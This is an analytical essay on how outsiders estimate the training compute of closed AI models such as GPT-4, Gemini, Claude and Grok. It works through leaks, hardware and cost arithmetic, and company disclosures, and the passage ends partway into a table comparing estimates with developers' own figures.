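Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. This raises their scores on many benchmarks with little extra training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve to OpenAI's GPT models and used it to compare GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored as well as the curve predicted for a model with about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Epoch AI thought o1 had most likely used less than 20% more compute than GPT-4o. If so, inferring o1's compute from this benchmark would overestimate it by a factor of at least 7.5.

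A reasoning model's score also depends on how long the user lets it think. Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to score as if it had been trained with more compute when it had a larger thinking budget, even though the trained model was the same. The implied gain in compute also depended on the benchmark, and with the largest budget it was four times as high on a mathematics competition test as on GPQA Diamond.

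Comparing benchmark scores can be very misleading, as with GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, on which GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. If ability rose with compute at the average rate they measured for three of Meta's model families, GPT-5 would have taken 28 times as much training compute as GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less, and it therefore doesn't infer the compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores.

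### Estimating size from what a model knows

A related method tests models on obscure facts, which they can't work out by reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's parameter count from its score on 1,400 factual questions. In a leave-one-out test on 93 open-weight models, the median factor error was 1.48, with 72% of estimates within a factor of 2 and 86% within a factor of 3. This test is much larger than Epoch AI's, but it measures accuracy for model size, not compute. Li also found no clear sign that newer models know more facts than older ones of the same size, so algorithmic progress should distort these estimates less.

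The method tends to underestimate models that refuse to answer many questions. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how well models remember well-known texts, and similarly gets only lower bounds on their size.

Neither method gives training compute directly. In Li's data, factual knowledge tracked a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters more closely than its active parameters. An outsider who estimated a closed model's total size this way would still have to guess what fraction was active and how many tokens the developer trained it on.

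## How good is the estimate for GPT-4?

OpenAI has never published a figure for the training compute of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In its technical report, the company cited competition and safety as reasons to give "no further details" about the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset. The company lost points for this in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a 2024 scorecard of its transparency. Outsiders have still converged on about 2e25 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists 2.1e25.

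| Date | Estimate | FLOP | Factor from 2.1e25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Forecast on an online forum | 5.6e24 | 3.7 (lower) |
| March 2023 | Forum calculation at the release | 2.9e25 | 1.4 (higher) |
| July 2023 | Leaked model size and token count | 2.2e25 | 1.04 (higher) |
| March 2024 | Inflection's comparison with its own model | 2.5e25 | 1.2 (higher) |

The last column does not show factor errors, because 2.1e25 is itself an outside estimate.

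### Before the release

In early 2023, a forecaster on an online forum estimated GPT-4's compute from hardware alone. The forecaster assumed that OpenAI would use between 2,000 and 15,000 Nvidia A100 chips for one to six months, and that each chip would perform 160 trillion FLOP per second, about half its peak of 312 trillion. A simulation with these ranges gave a median of 5.6e24 FLOP, with a quarter of the results above 9.7e24.

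The forecast was weakest on the number of chips. One reader noted that in May 2020 Microsoft had announced a supercomputer with 10,000 chips for OpenAI, and another noted that the machine had grown since then. If the details that leaked in July 2023 are right, the forecast's typical chip count of about 5,500 was too low by a factor of 4.6. Its typical duration was also somewhat short, but its chip speed was too high by a factor of 1.5, which kept the overall gap below a factor of 4.

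The forecaster then estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, would suit that budget. Operation counting gives 4.2e24 FLOP for that model, within a factor of 1.4 of the hardware estimate. The two figures agreed because the forecaster had derived one from the other, and both were probably far too low.

### The calculation at the release

When GPT-4 came out, a forum commenter made a new estimate with many more chips, at a utilisation of 50%:

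25,000 × 300e12 × 0.5 × 90 days × 86,400 = 2.9e25 FLOP

The commenter rounded this to 3e25. The utilisation was optimistic but possible. In January 2023, SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* had put the upper limit for A100s training large language models at about 60%.

The commenter guessed the training time from dates. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the commenter believed OpenAI had first used the same machine for GPT-3.5, which left three to four months for GPT-4. Another reader objected that OpenAI had made GPT-3.5 available by mid-March 2022, so at least five months remained. With 150 days instead of 90, the same formula gives 4.9e25 FLOP.

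The chip count came from an investment bank. The commenter credited JP Morgan, but the link posted in reply to a request for the source led to a discussion of a Morgan Stanley note. According to another forum user, that note gave 25,000 as the number of chips for training GPT-5 and implied that OpenAI had used most of them for GPT-4. That user thought GPT-4 had likely used between 10,000 and 25,000 chips. The midpoint, 17,500, would reduce the estimate to about 2e25.

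### The leak of July 2023

On 10 July 2023, Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, described the model in detail for SemiAnalysis's paying subscribers. They wrote that they had gathered the information "from many sources". By the next day, the details were on Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). A surviving copy, *GPT-4 Tokens*, gives about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats. The standard rule then gives:

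6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.2e25 FLOP

The leaked text gives its own total of 2.15e25 FLOP. Its description of the model is consistent with its parameter counts. GPT-4 supposedly has 16 experts of 111 billion parameters each, plus 55 billion shared parameters, and uses two experts for each token. That makes 1.83 trillion parameters in total, of which 277 billion are active for each token.

The copies are less reliable than their precise numbers make them look. *GPT-4 Tokens* mixes the reported facts with someone's opinions about the training data. It also gives the compute needed to generate one token as 560 trillion FLOP, when 280 billion active parameters imply 560 billion. The LifeArchitect site's page *GPT-4*, which traces the leak to a deleted tweet, summarises the design as 15 experts of 120 billion parameters. This gives almost the same total number of parameters but changes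 the number and size of the experts.

Compute depends much more on the number of active parameters than on the total. Three weeks before the leak, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, had said that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. That makes 1.76 trillion in total, which is close to the leaked figure, and The Decoder treated the SemiAnalysis report as confirming most of what people like Hotz had shared. But training on 13 trillion tokens would take at least 3.4e25 FLOP if each token used two of Hotz's experts, while the experts would account for 1.7e25 FLOP if each token used only one.

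### A check that had to succeed

The leaked text also describes training on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. These figures give 1.9e25 to 2.4e25 FLOP, which looks like confirmation by a second method.

The agreement between the two methods probably isn't independent confirmation of the estimate. At their peak speed, 25,000 A100s would perform 6.1e25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.7e25 in 100 days. Dividing the total from operation counting by these figures gives a utilisation of 36% and 32%, exactly the range in the leaked text. Whoever compiled the leaked figures seems to have calculated the utilisation from the model size, token count, number of chips and training days, in which case the two methods would agree even if some of those numbers were wrong.

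The calculated utilisation is still a useful plausibility check, because it falls within the usual range of 30% to 50%. The same chips would have needed to average about 100% of their peak to process three times as many tokens, and only about 11% to process a third as many. So if the chip count and duration are right, the compute is probably between 1.8e25 and 3.4e25 FLOP.

The cost in the leak fits slightly less well. At $1 per chip-hour, $63 million buys 63 million chip-hours, but 25,000 chips running for 100 days would use only 60 million. This small difference suggests that somebody rounded numbers or combined them from different calculations.

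It is also unclear what the 2.2e25 FLOP estimate should include. According to the leaked text, OpenAI trained the version that handles images on about 2 trillion more tokens. At 280 billion active parameters, this would add 3.4e24 FLOP and bring the total to about 2.5e25. Utilisation was also low, according to the text, partly because failures forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. A count of training tokens would not include any work the chips had to repeat.

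### Where Epoch AI's figure comes from

Epoch AI based its estimate on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, and its published work strongly hints at the numbers it used. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data and gives the training time as 90 to 100 days, the same range as the leak.

Cottier and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, enough for around 26,000 A100 chips. They list a price of $15,000 per chip, which they multiply by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover networking, for a total of about $30,600 per installed chip.

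Their other cost estimate points to the same inputs. They put the loss in the hardware's value during training, plus electricity, at $40 million. Applying their depreciation formula to 25,000 chips over 95 days gives about $37 million before electricity. The compute estimate is equally easy to reproduce:

25,000 × 312e12 × 0.33 × 95 days × 86,400 = 2.1e25 FLOP

This reconstruction shows that Epoch AI's estimate and the leak probably rest on nearly the same chip count and training duration, so their agreement adds little evidence that either is accurate. The reconstruction doesn't prove that Epoch AI used the leak.

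Epoch AI labels the estimate "Speculative" in its documentation but "Low-precision" in its list of large models. The Speculative label's 90% interval runs from 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. The bottom of that range is only about twice the compute of GPT-3, which seems too low for a model so much more capable. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs*, Epoch AI's researchers used a much narrower range of 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP when they studied whether older hardware could have trained GPT-4.

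### How independent are the estimates?

The figure of 25,000 chips was public by March 2023, four months before it appeared in the leaked text. Epoch AI's cost estimates imply nearly the same number. Several people with inside knowledge may have reported the true figure, or a single rumour about OpenAI's chips may have reached the bank, SemiAnalysis's sources and Epoch AI by different routes. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

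People in the industry were exchanging such information. After Hotz's remarks, Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch, wrote that he might have heard the same and guessed that "info like this is passed around". SemiAnalysis had also discussed GPT-4's architecture in general terms in January 2023, before the model's release. By the time the full details appeared in July, even well-informed people could have been repeating one another.

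The estimators also read each other's work. *Report on Frontier Model Training*, an essay posted on a forum in 2023, cites compute estimates from both Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis, and its author thanks Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, for feedback. The essay estimates that renting the hardware for GPT-4's final run cost about $60 million, close to the leaked $63 million. The essay, the leak and Epoch AI's estimate probably draw on much of the same evidence, so together they provide less confirmation than three independent estimates would. Epoch AI warns that some of its Speculative estimates may rely on leaks.

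Readers of the essay also questioned which chips OpenAI had used. According to a leak that one of them cited, OpenAI had reused many of GPT-3's chips for GPT-4. GPT-3 ran on V100s, which have about 40% of the A100's peak speed. The author was fairly confident that OpenAI had used only A100s for GPT-4. If half of the 25,000 chips had been V100s, their combined peak speed would have been 30% lower, and so would the estimate at the same utilisation.

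The leaked model size and token count are the best candidates for separate evidence, because nobody could have derived them from the number of chips alone. But both come from unnamed sources in the same SemiAnalysis report that supplied the hardware figures. SemiAnalysis's June 2024 estimate of about 2e25 FLOP doesn't add a second source, since the firm could have reused its earlier work. Patel and Wong also wrote that OpenAI had wanted to "scale 100x" from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A hundred times GPT-3's compute would be 3.1e25 FLOP, but this was an aim rather than a measurement, and the report of it came from the same firm.

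### Inflection's 40%

Inflection AI's statement in March 2024 that Inflection-2.5 had taken 40% of GPT-4's compute is a different kind of clue. Epoch AI used it to estimate Inflection-2.5, but the calculation can also run the other way, because Inflection had published a total of 1.0e25 FLOP for the previous model, Inflection-2. If the new model took the same amount, then:

1.0e25 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5e25 FLOP for GPT-4

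This is 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate. If "40%" was rounded from a figure between 35% and 45%, the result is between 2.2e25 and 2.9e25.

The calculation has to assume how much compute Inflection-2.5 used, because Inflection gave that only as a share of GPT-4's. Inflection-2.5 was better than its predecessor and may have taken more compute, which would raise the estimate for GPT-4. If Inflection-2.5 took 2e25 FLOP, GPT-4 took 5e25. If Inflection instead found a more efficient training method and used only 7e24, the estimate for GPT-4 would be 1.8e25.

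A more serious problem is that Inflection was a competitor of OpenAI and had no obvious access to its records. By March 2024, the leaked total had been public for eight months, and Inflection may have divided its own compute by that total or by a similar outside estimate. If so, calculating GPT-4's compute from the percentage would only give back the number Inflection started with. The percentage is useful only if someone at Inflection knew the true figure, and there is no public evidence that anyone did.

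### Nvidia, Microsoft and the 2026 trial

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in his keynote at the company's GTC conference in March 2024 that training a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters had taken three to five months on 25,000 chips of the A100's generation. At 30% to 50% utilisation, that is between 1.8e25 and 5.1e25 FLOP. Nvidia made the chips, so Huang was better placed than most to check how many OpenAI used, but both the chip count and the model size had already appeared in the leak. His longer range for the training time is a reason to take estimates above 2e25 FLOP seriously.

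Microsoft built the machines used to train GPT-4. In 2020 it announced a supercomputer with 10,000 chips, but that was two years before GPT-4 finished training, so the figure is weak evidence of the supercomputer's size during the training run.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026. Microsoft's Kevin Scott testified about OpenAI's early requests for computing power, according to an Associated Press report carried by the radio station AM 870 The Answer. He spoke of giant data centres full of very expensive equipment, which doesn't help in estimating the compute used to train a particular model. No trial exhibit or securities filing is known to give GPT-4's training compute.

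### Why agreement is not accuracy

Without a figure from OpenAI, the factor error of the 2.1e25 estimate is unknown. Agreement between outsiders can't fill the gap, partly because very different accounts of the training run lead to almost the same total:

| A100 chips | Days | Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 95 | 34% | 2.2e25 |
| 17,500 | 90 | 50% | 2.1e25 |
| 10,000 | 180 | 40% | 1.9e25 |

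At most one of these accounts can be right, and we can't tell which from the totals. Analysts who already know the popular answer may also choose assumptions that lead to it. The last row comes from a forum discussion in which one participant wrote that OpenAI was widely believed to have used about 10,000 chips. Another participant had found a figure of 20,000. They calculated that 10,000 chips would need six months to reach the rumoured 2e25, and concluded that this was still plausible.

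The participant who did this calculation also offered a check that doesn't depend on the hardware rumours. Llama 3 405B took 3.8e25 FLOP and was about as capable as GPT-4. If GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, it could have reached that level with less compute, so 2e25 is reasonable. The comparison supports the order of magnitude but is too rough to separate 2e25 from 4e25, because GPT-4 is older and OpenAI may have used less efficient methods.

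The values people have seriously proposed for GPT-4's training give a rough range, from 7.3e24 FLOP (10,000 chips for 90 days at 30% utilisation) to 6.1e25 FLOP (25,000 chips for 180 days at 50% utilisation). Epoch AI's estimate is within a factor of 3 of both extremes, so it is probably much better than its Speculative label implies. But the range reflects only how much the rumours differ, and OpenAI's true figure could lie outside it if the rumours are all wrong in the same way.

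## What can be said about Gemini, Claude, Grok and later closed models?

No official training compute total is known for the leading models of Google, Anthropic or xAI either. But these companies have commented on costs and hardware, and in December 2026 Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its recent models. Outsiders can check some of the estimates against these statements, at least roughly.

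| Model | Epoch AI's figure (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | Hardware reports and benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6e25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4e25 | Anthropic's remark about cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | Statements by xAI and Elon Musk |
| Grok 4 | About 5e26 | Statements by xAI |
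| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-5 | None | Judged to be below GPT-4.5 |

### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0e25 FLOP. In February 2024, a forecasting website reportedly gave Epoch's figure as 9e25, almost twice as much. SemiAnalysis put the model at about 7e25 in a June 2024 chart, and an analyst on an online forum later settled on 8e25.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the training time, which Google did not disclose. Google said that it used TPU v4 chips, which it designs itself, in groups of 4,096 spread across several data centres. SemiAnalysis reportedly thought that Google could have used 14 groups, or about 57,000 chips. The Information reported that Google had gathered 77,000 for the Gemini project. Each chip has a peak speed of 275e12 FLOP per second, which gives these totals at 40% utilisation:

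| Training time | 57,000 chips | 77,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6e25 | 2.2e25 |
| 3 months | 4.9e25 | 6.6e25 |
| 4 months | 6.5e25 | 8.8e25 |
| 6 months | 9.8e25 | 1.3e26 |

The notebook behind Epoch AI's estimate gave a training time of 3 to 6 months in its text but used 1 to 6 months in its code. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are 4.2 and 2.4 months, respectively. The code produced a hardware estimate of 6e25 FLOP, and the forum analyst found that changing the range to match the text raised it to 1e26. The published figure is lower than either, presumably because it also draws on a lower estimate from benchmark scores.

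The notebook also assumed utilisation of 40% to 60%, which the analyst considered too high. With the more usual 30% to 50% and the longer training time, the hardware estimate would be about 8e25.

The analyst reached 8e25 differently. If Google used 57,000 chips, it would have needed about four months to reach SemiAnalysis's estimate of 7e25. Four months on 77,000 chips would give 9e25 (the analyst's post has 9e27, an obvious slip), and 8e25 lies between the two. SemiAnalysis's work therefore influenced all three current estimates, so their agreement to within a factor of 1.6 is weak evidence that they are accurate.

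### What Anthropic's cost remarks rule out

Dario Amodei's remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train is vague, but it rules out some guesses. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $1 million pays for about 7e23 FLOP. If "a few" means two to five, training cost $20 million to $50 million, enough for 1.4e25 to 3.6e25 FLOP. Allowing for prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and utilisation of 30% to 50% widens the range to between 7e24 and 5.9e25 FLOP.

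Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6e25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits Amodei's remark, but only at the top of the narrower range. That much compute would have cost $51 million at the standard price and utilisation. Epoch also gives a range of 1e25 to 4e25 elsewhere in the same list. An estimate of 1e26 would be hard to reconcile with the remark, because that much compute would have cost $84 million even at $1.50 an hour and 50% utilisation. However, the remark may not be an independent check on the 3.6e25 estimate, since the list cites both and the estimate may have been made after the remark.

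Amodei also said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not involved any larger or more expensive model. This matters because a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI points out that it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one.

Epoch AI used a similar remark about cost to estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4e25 FLOP, almost the same as its estimate for the model's predecessor. Data that Anthropic published later supports this similarity. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On Anthropic's index of ability, however, the three models scored 130, 133 and 140, so an outsider who inferred compute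 from test scores would probably have concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took considerably more.

### An upper limit for the Claude models of 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, adds that many of the models took considerably less and that the 1e26 figure includes reinforcement learning.

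In a reply to backslashN, another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, compared the limit with an earlier guess that Anthropic had initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3e26 FLOP. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them:

6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion = 3.0e26 FLOP

After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the parameter count to 450 billion and the ratio to 60 tokens per parameter:

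6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion = 7.3e25 FLOP

Nesov changed his hardware assumptions to match, halving the number of chips from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000 and replacing 8-bit numbers with 16-bit ones, which halves the speed of each chip. Together these changes account for the fourfold reduction.

If the Opus models that Nesov had in mind are below Anthropic's limit, the original guess was at least three times too high. Nesov thought that versions 4.5 to 4.8 probably were. This is a rare case in which an inference about a closed model can be checked against a developer's statement. But Anthropic gave a limit rather than a total, and it said "most" without naming the models.

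The same mistake had inflated Nesov's forecasts for later models. For the large model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027, Nesov cut the forecast from 6e27 to 1.5e27 FLOP, again a factor of four.

The limit also casts some doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 1.5e26 for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. Epoch reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and gave a range of 5e25 to 2e26. If Anthropic trained later and better Opus models with less than 1e26, the lower half of that range looks more likely. But Anthropic may have become more efficient since then, so the original figure could still be right.

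Anthropic's largest models may well exceed the limit. Nesov expected Mythos and Fable to exceed it, and used 3e26 FLOP as a working figure for Fable 5.0. Another outside researcher speculated, based on Anthropic's overall compute supply, that Mythos took around 1e27 FLOP.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Musk said that Grok 3's pretraining took ten times as much compute as Grok 2's. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0e25 FLOP, so his remark implies 3e26 for Grok 3, but Epoch AI lists 4.6e26. Both figures are possible on the roughly 100,000 H100s that xAI is thought to have used. At 40% utilisation, those chips perform 3.4e24 FLOP a day, so 3e26 would take 88 days and 4.6e26 would take 135 days. The evidence therefore supports a figure of a few times 1e26, but it is too imprecise to distinguish between estimates that differ by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI nevertheless tags its estimate "High-precision", the same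 tag it gives Llama 3.1 405B, whose size and token count Meta published.

Grok 4's compute is harder to estimate because of its reinforcement learning. A slide at xAI's launch event seemed to show that Grok 4 used as much reinforcement learning as pretraining, and about as much pretraining as Grok 3. It was unclear whether the slide compared FLOP or chip time. A forum analyst thought it was almost certainly chip time, and estimated from xAI's prices for reading and writing text that a chip might do a fifth as much calculation per hour in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. If pretraining took 3e26 FLOP, the total would be 3.6e26 FLOP by the analyst's estimate, or 6e26 if the slide compared FLOP.

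In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 H100s for 103 days. At the usual utilisation of 30% to 50% in a 16-bit format, this gives 2.6e26 to 4.4e26 FLOP. Epoch's other estimate, about 5e26 FLOP, would require 57% utilisation, or about 29% if xAI used 8-bit numbers throughout. A long phase of reinforcement learning should have lowered utilisation, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile unless xAI used 8-bit numbers for much of the training.

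Epoch AI calculated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways, once from rental prices and once from hardware depreciation plus electricity. Both gave $490 million, but both used the same estimate of 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm the amount of training. Epoch AI's estimates for electricity (310 GWh), water and carbon emissions also depend on the chip-hours. Epoch AI warned that xAI's statements are often vague and that its own figures for compute and chip-hours are very uncertain.

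### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI's list gives 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, a figure inferred from benchmark scores. In a later analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI worked from hardware instead, because it had better evidence about the chips and the training time than about the FLOP. It used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and another outsider's estimate of the cluster's size.

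| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Training time | 90 days | 165 days |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Implied compute at 40% utilisation | 1.2e26 | 5.6e26 |
| Implied cost | $130 million | $1.2 billion |

The last two rows are products of the institute's inputs. The low and high ends are both unlikely, because all the inputs would have to be low or all of them high. The midpoint for compute on a logarithmic scale is 2.6e26 FLOP, four times the figure in the list. If the information about the data centre is right, the hardware estimate is the better one.

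Even the cost of GPT-4.5 is uncertain. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI gave $200 million as an example of what OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4.5. In a footnote to the same passage, it suggests that the cost was only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, $200 million would pay for 1.4e26 FLOP and $500 million for 3.6e26.

Epoch AI published no number for GPT-5's training compute, but considered it very likely that the model took less than GPT-4.5. It argued that new reinforcement learning methods let OpenAI get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. For example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match a model that had cost $200 million to pretrain. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time than the company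 had while competing with Anthropic and others.

This is an argument about what OpenAI had reason to do, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. It also depends on counting only the final run. Epoch AI thought that, with experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. A year later, the *New York Times* put GPT-6 Astra's training compute at nearly an octillion (1e27) calculations, according to *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026). That would be about twice Grok 4's compute and at least 1.8 times the high estimate for GPT-4.5. OpenAI isn't known to have published the figure, so it is safest to treat it as another outside estimate.

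### Why many newer models have no figure

Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without a compute figure. These are reasoning models, so their benchmark scores are a poor guide to training compute, and the developers have revealed too little for Epoch to use its other methods. Epoch included them because OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as good as GPT-4o, Google probably built Gemini 2.5 Pro on one at least as good as Gemini 1.5 Pro, and both companies had enough hardware to train a model with more than 1e25 FLOP.

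Outsiders can have a rough idea of a model's training compute even when the list gives no figure. In a footnote to its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI named o3 among the models that took less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, which puts o3 below about 6e25 FLOP. The list omits this rough limit.

Video models are even harder to estimate, since they have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo models with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 1e25 FLOP to train. Users preferred Sora and Veo 2 to Movie Gen, and OpenAI and Google had more hardware than Meta, so Epoch AI concluded that the models had probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP, but did not say by how much. Its analysis of OpenAI's spending used a hundredfold range for Sora Turbo, from 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP.

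Few, if any, estimates seem to exist for 2026 models. The list contains none, and in September 2026 Epoch AI's summary still gave Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run. Part of that summary may have been out of date, since it said the database had 3,200 models, while other Epoch AI pages say 3,500 or more. But if the summary was current, the database had no estimate above 5e26 for any model released in the first eight months of 2026.

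These gaps also make forecasts hard to check. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that fewer of its own models will pass that threshold than their performance might imply. Nobody can count other developers' models above that threshold while so many leading models have no compute figure.

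### What company accounts can test

AI companies have begun to publish audited accounts and stock-market filings, which are more reliable than remarks by executives. But these documents mostly report total spending on compute, and a single training run is only a small part of that.

Epoch AI calculated from investor documents shown to journalists that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. This included $1 billion of research costs that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. If the period was four years, the total would be $7 billion. The documents dated from September, so the spending for the last quarter was a projection.

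OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion, close to half paid to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's filing reports $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts these costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. MiniMax and Z.ai reported their research and development compute separately, and Denain and Wu converted the amounts to dollars.

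The table shows how much compute these sums could buy at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation.

| Company and period | Spending | Equivalent compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 (research and development) | $5 billion | 3.6e27 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 (all compute and infrastructure) | Nearly $10 billion | 7e27 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 (research and development) | $141 million | 1.0e26 |
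| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 (research and development) | $216 million | 1.5e26 |

Each total is a rough ceiling for any model the company trained in that period. For Anthropic, the ceiling is far too high to be useful. The accounts are compatible with a run of 1e26 FLOP, which would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of one quarter's spending, and with a run of 1e27 FLOP, which would cost 14%.

The ceilings for MiniMax and Z.ai are tighter, and would rule out either company having trained a model with 3e26 FLOP in that year. They are still loose, since even Denain and Wu's high estimate for MiniMax's Hailuo 02, $51 million, is well below the company's $141 million ceiling. Z.ai's total may also be incomplete, because it covers only fees paid to outside providers and not the company's own hardware.

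Companies also have good reasons to spend most of their compute on other things. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained on a podcast that a developer wants to be sure of its methods before it commits to a large run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A data centre's capacity is therefore a poor guide to one model's compute. Lee calculated that in December 2025 a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. That is about 4.8e26 FLOP a month, and Microsoft could spend it on one model like Grok 4 or on hundreds of experiments.

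Filings also reveal future commitments, but these tell us even less about the compute used in any one training run. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. SpaceX's filing disclosed a contract for Anthropic to use xAI's computers at a reported $1.25 billion a month (Smalera, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*). At $2 an hour, that would pay for 625 million H100-hours a month, two and a half times the estimate for Grok 4's entire training. The contract shows how much compute xAI can sell, but not how much it used to train Grok.

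A breakdown of compute by purpose would be more useful than total spending. *Anthropic's Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measurements that the company wants the public to be able to follow, one of which is how it allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data so they can monitor such figures. They could then check how much compute goes to developing new models, though the public would still need a separate figure for each final run.

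## How often do estimates fall within a factor of two, three or ten?

At least four outside estimates allow a fair test, meaning that each came before the developer's figure, measured the same thing and wasn't a copy. Three are within a factor of 1.3 of the developer's figure, which is encouraging for models whose developers publish most of the inputs. The fourth is 3.4 times too high, and it is the only one for which the outsider had to work from indirect evidence.

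### The scorecard

The oldest pair dates from 2020, when OpenAI wanted to compare GPT-3 with earlier language models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, it estimated the compute of Google's T5 models. The largest has 11 billion parameters, half of them active for each token, and trained on 1 trillion tokens:

6 × 5.5 billion × 1 trillion = 3.3e22 FLOP

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, April 2021) gives Google's own figure of 4.05e22 FLOP, 1.2 times OpenAI's estimate. This is an unusually good test of the standard rule because Google got its total without the rule, by multiplying the measured speed of each chip, 45.6 trillion FLOP per second, by 512 chips and 20 days. OpenAI had left out attention, which it thought was usually less than 10% of the total, so attention explains at most about half of the gap. The cause of the rest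 is unclear.

DeepSeek-V3 only just counts as a test of outside estimates, because it tests the calculation but not whether outsiders could have inferred the inputs. DeepSeek had already published the model's size, token count and chip-hours when Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* checked them, but didn't publish the number of operations per token until four months later.

The estimate for R1 comes from the same article and was published eight months before DeepSeek's own figure. The table converts both costs into chip-hours at $2 an hour, the price both sources used.

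| Model | Estimator | Estimate | Developer's figure | Factor error | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | OpenAI | 3.3e22 FLOP (May 2020) | 4.05e22 FLOP (April 2021) | 1.2 (too low) | Calculation |
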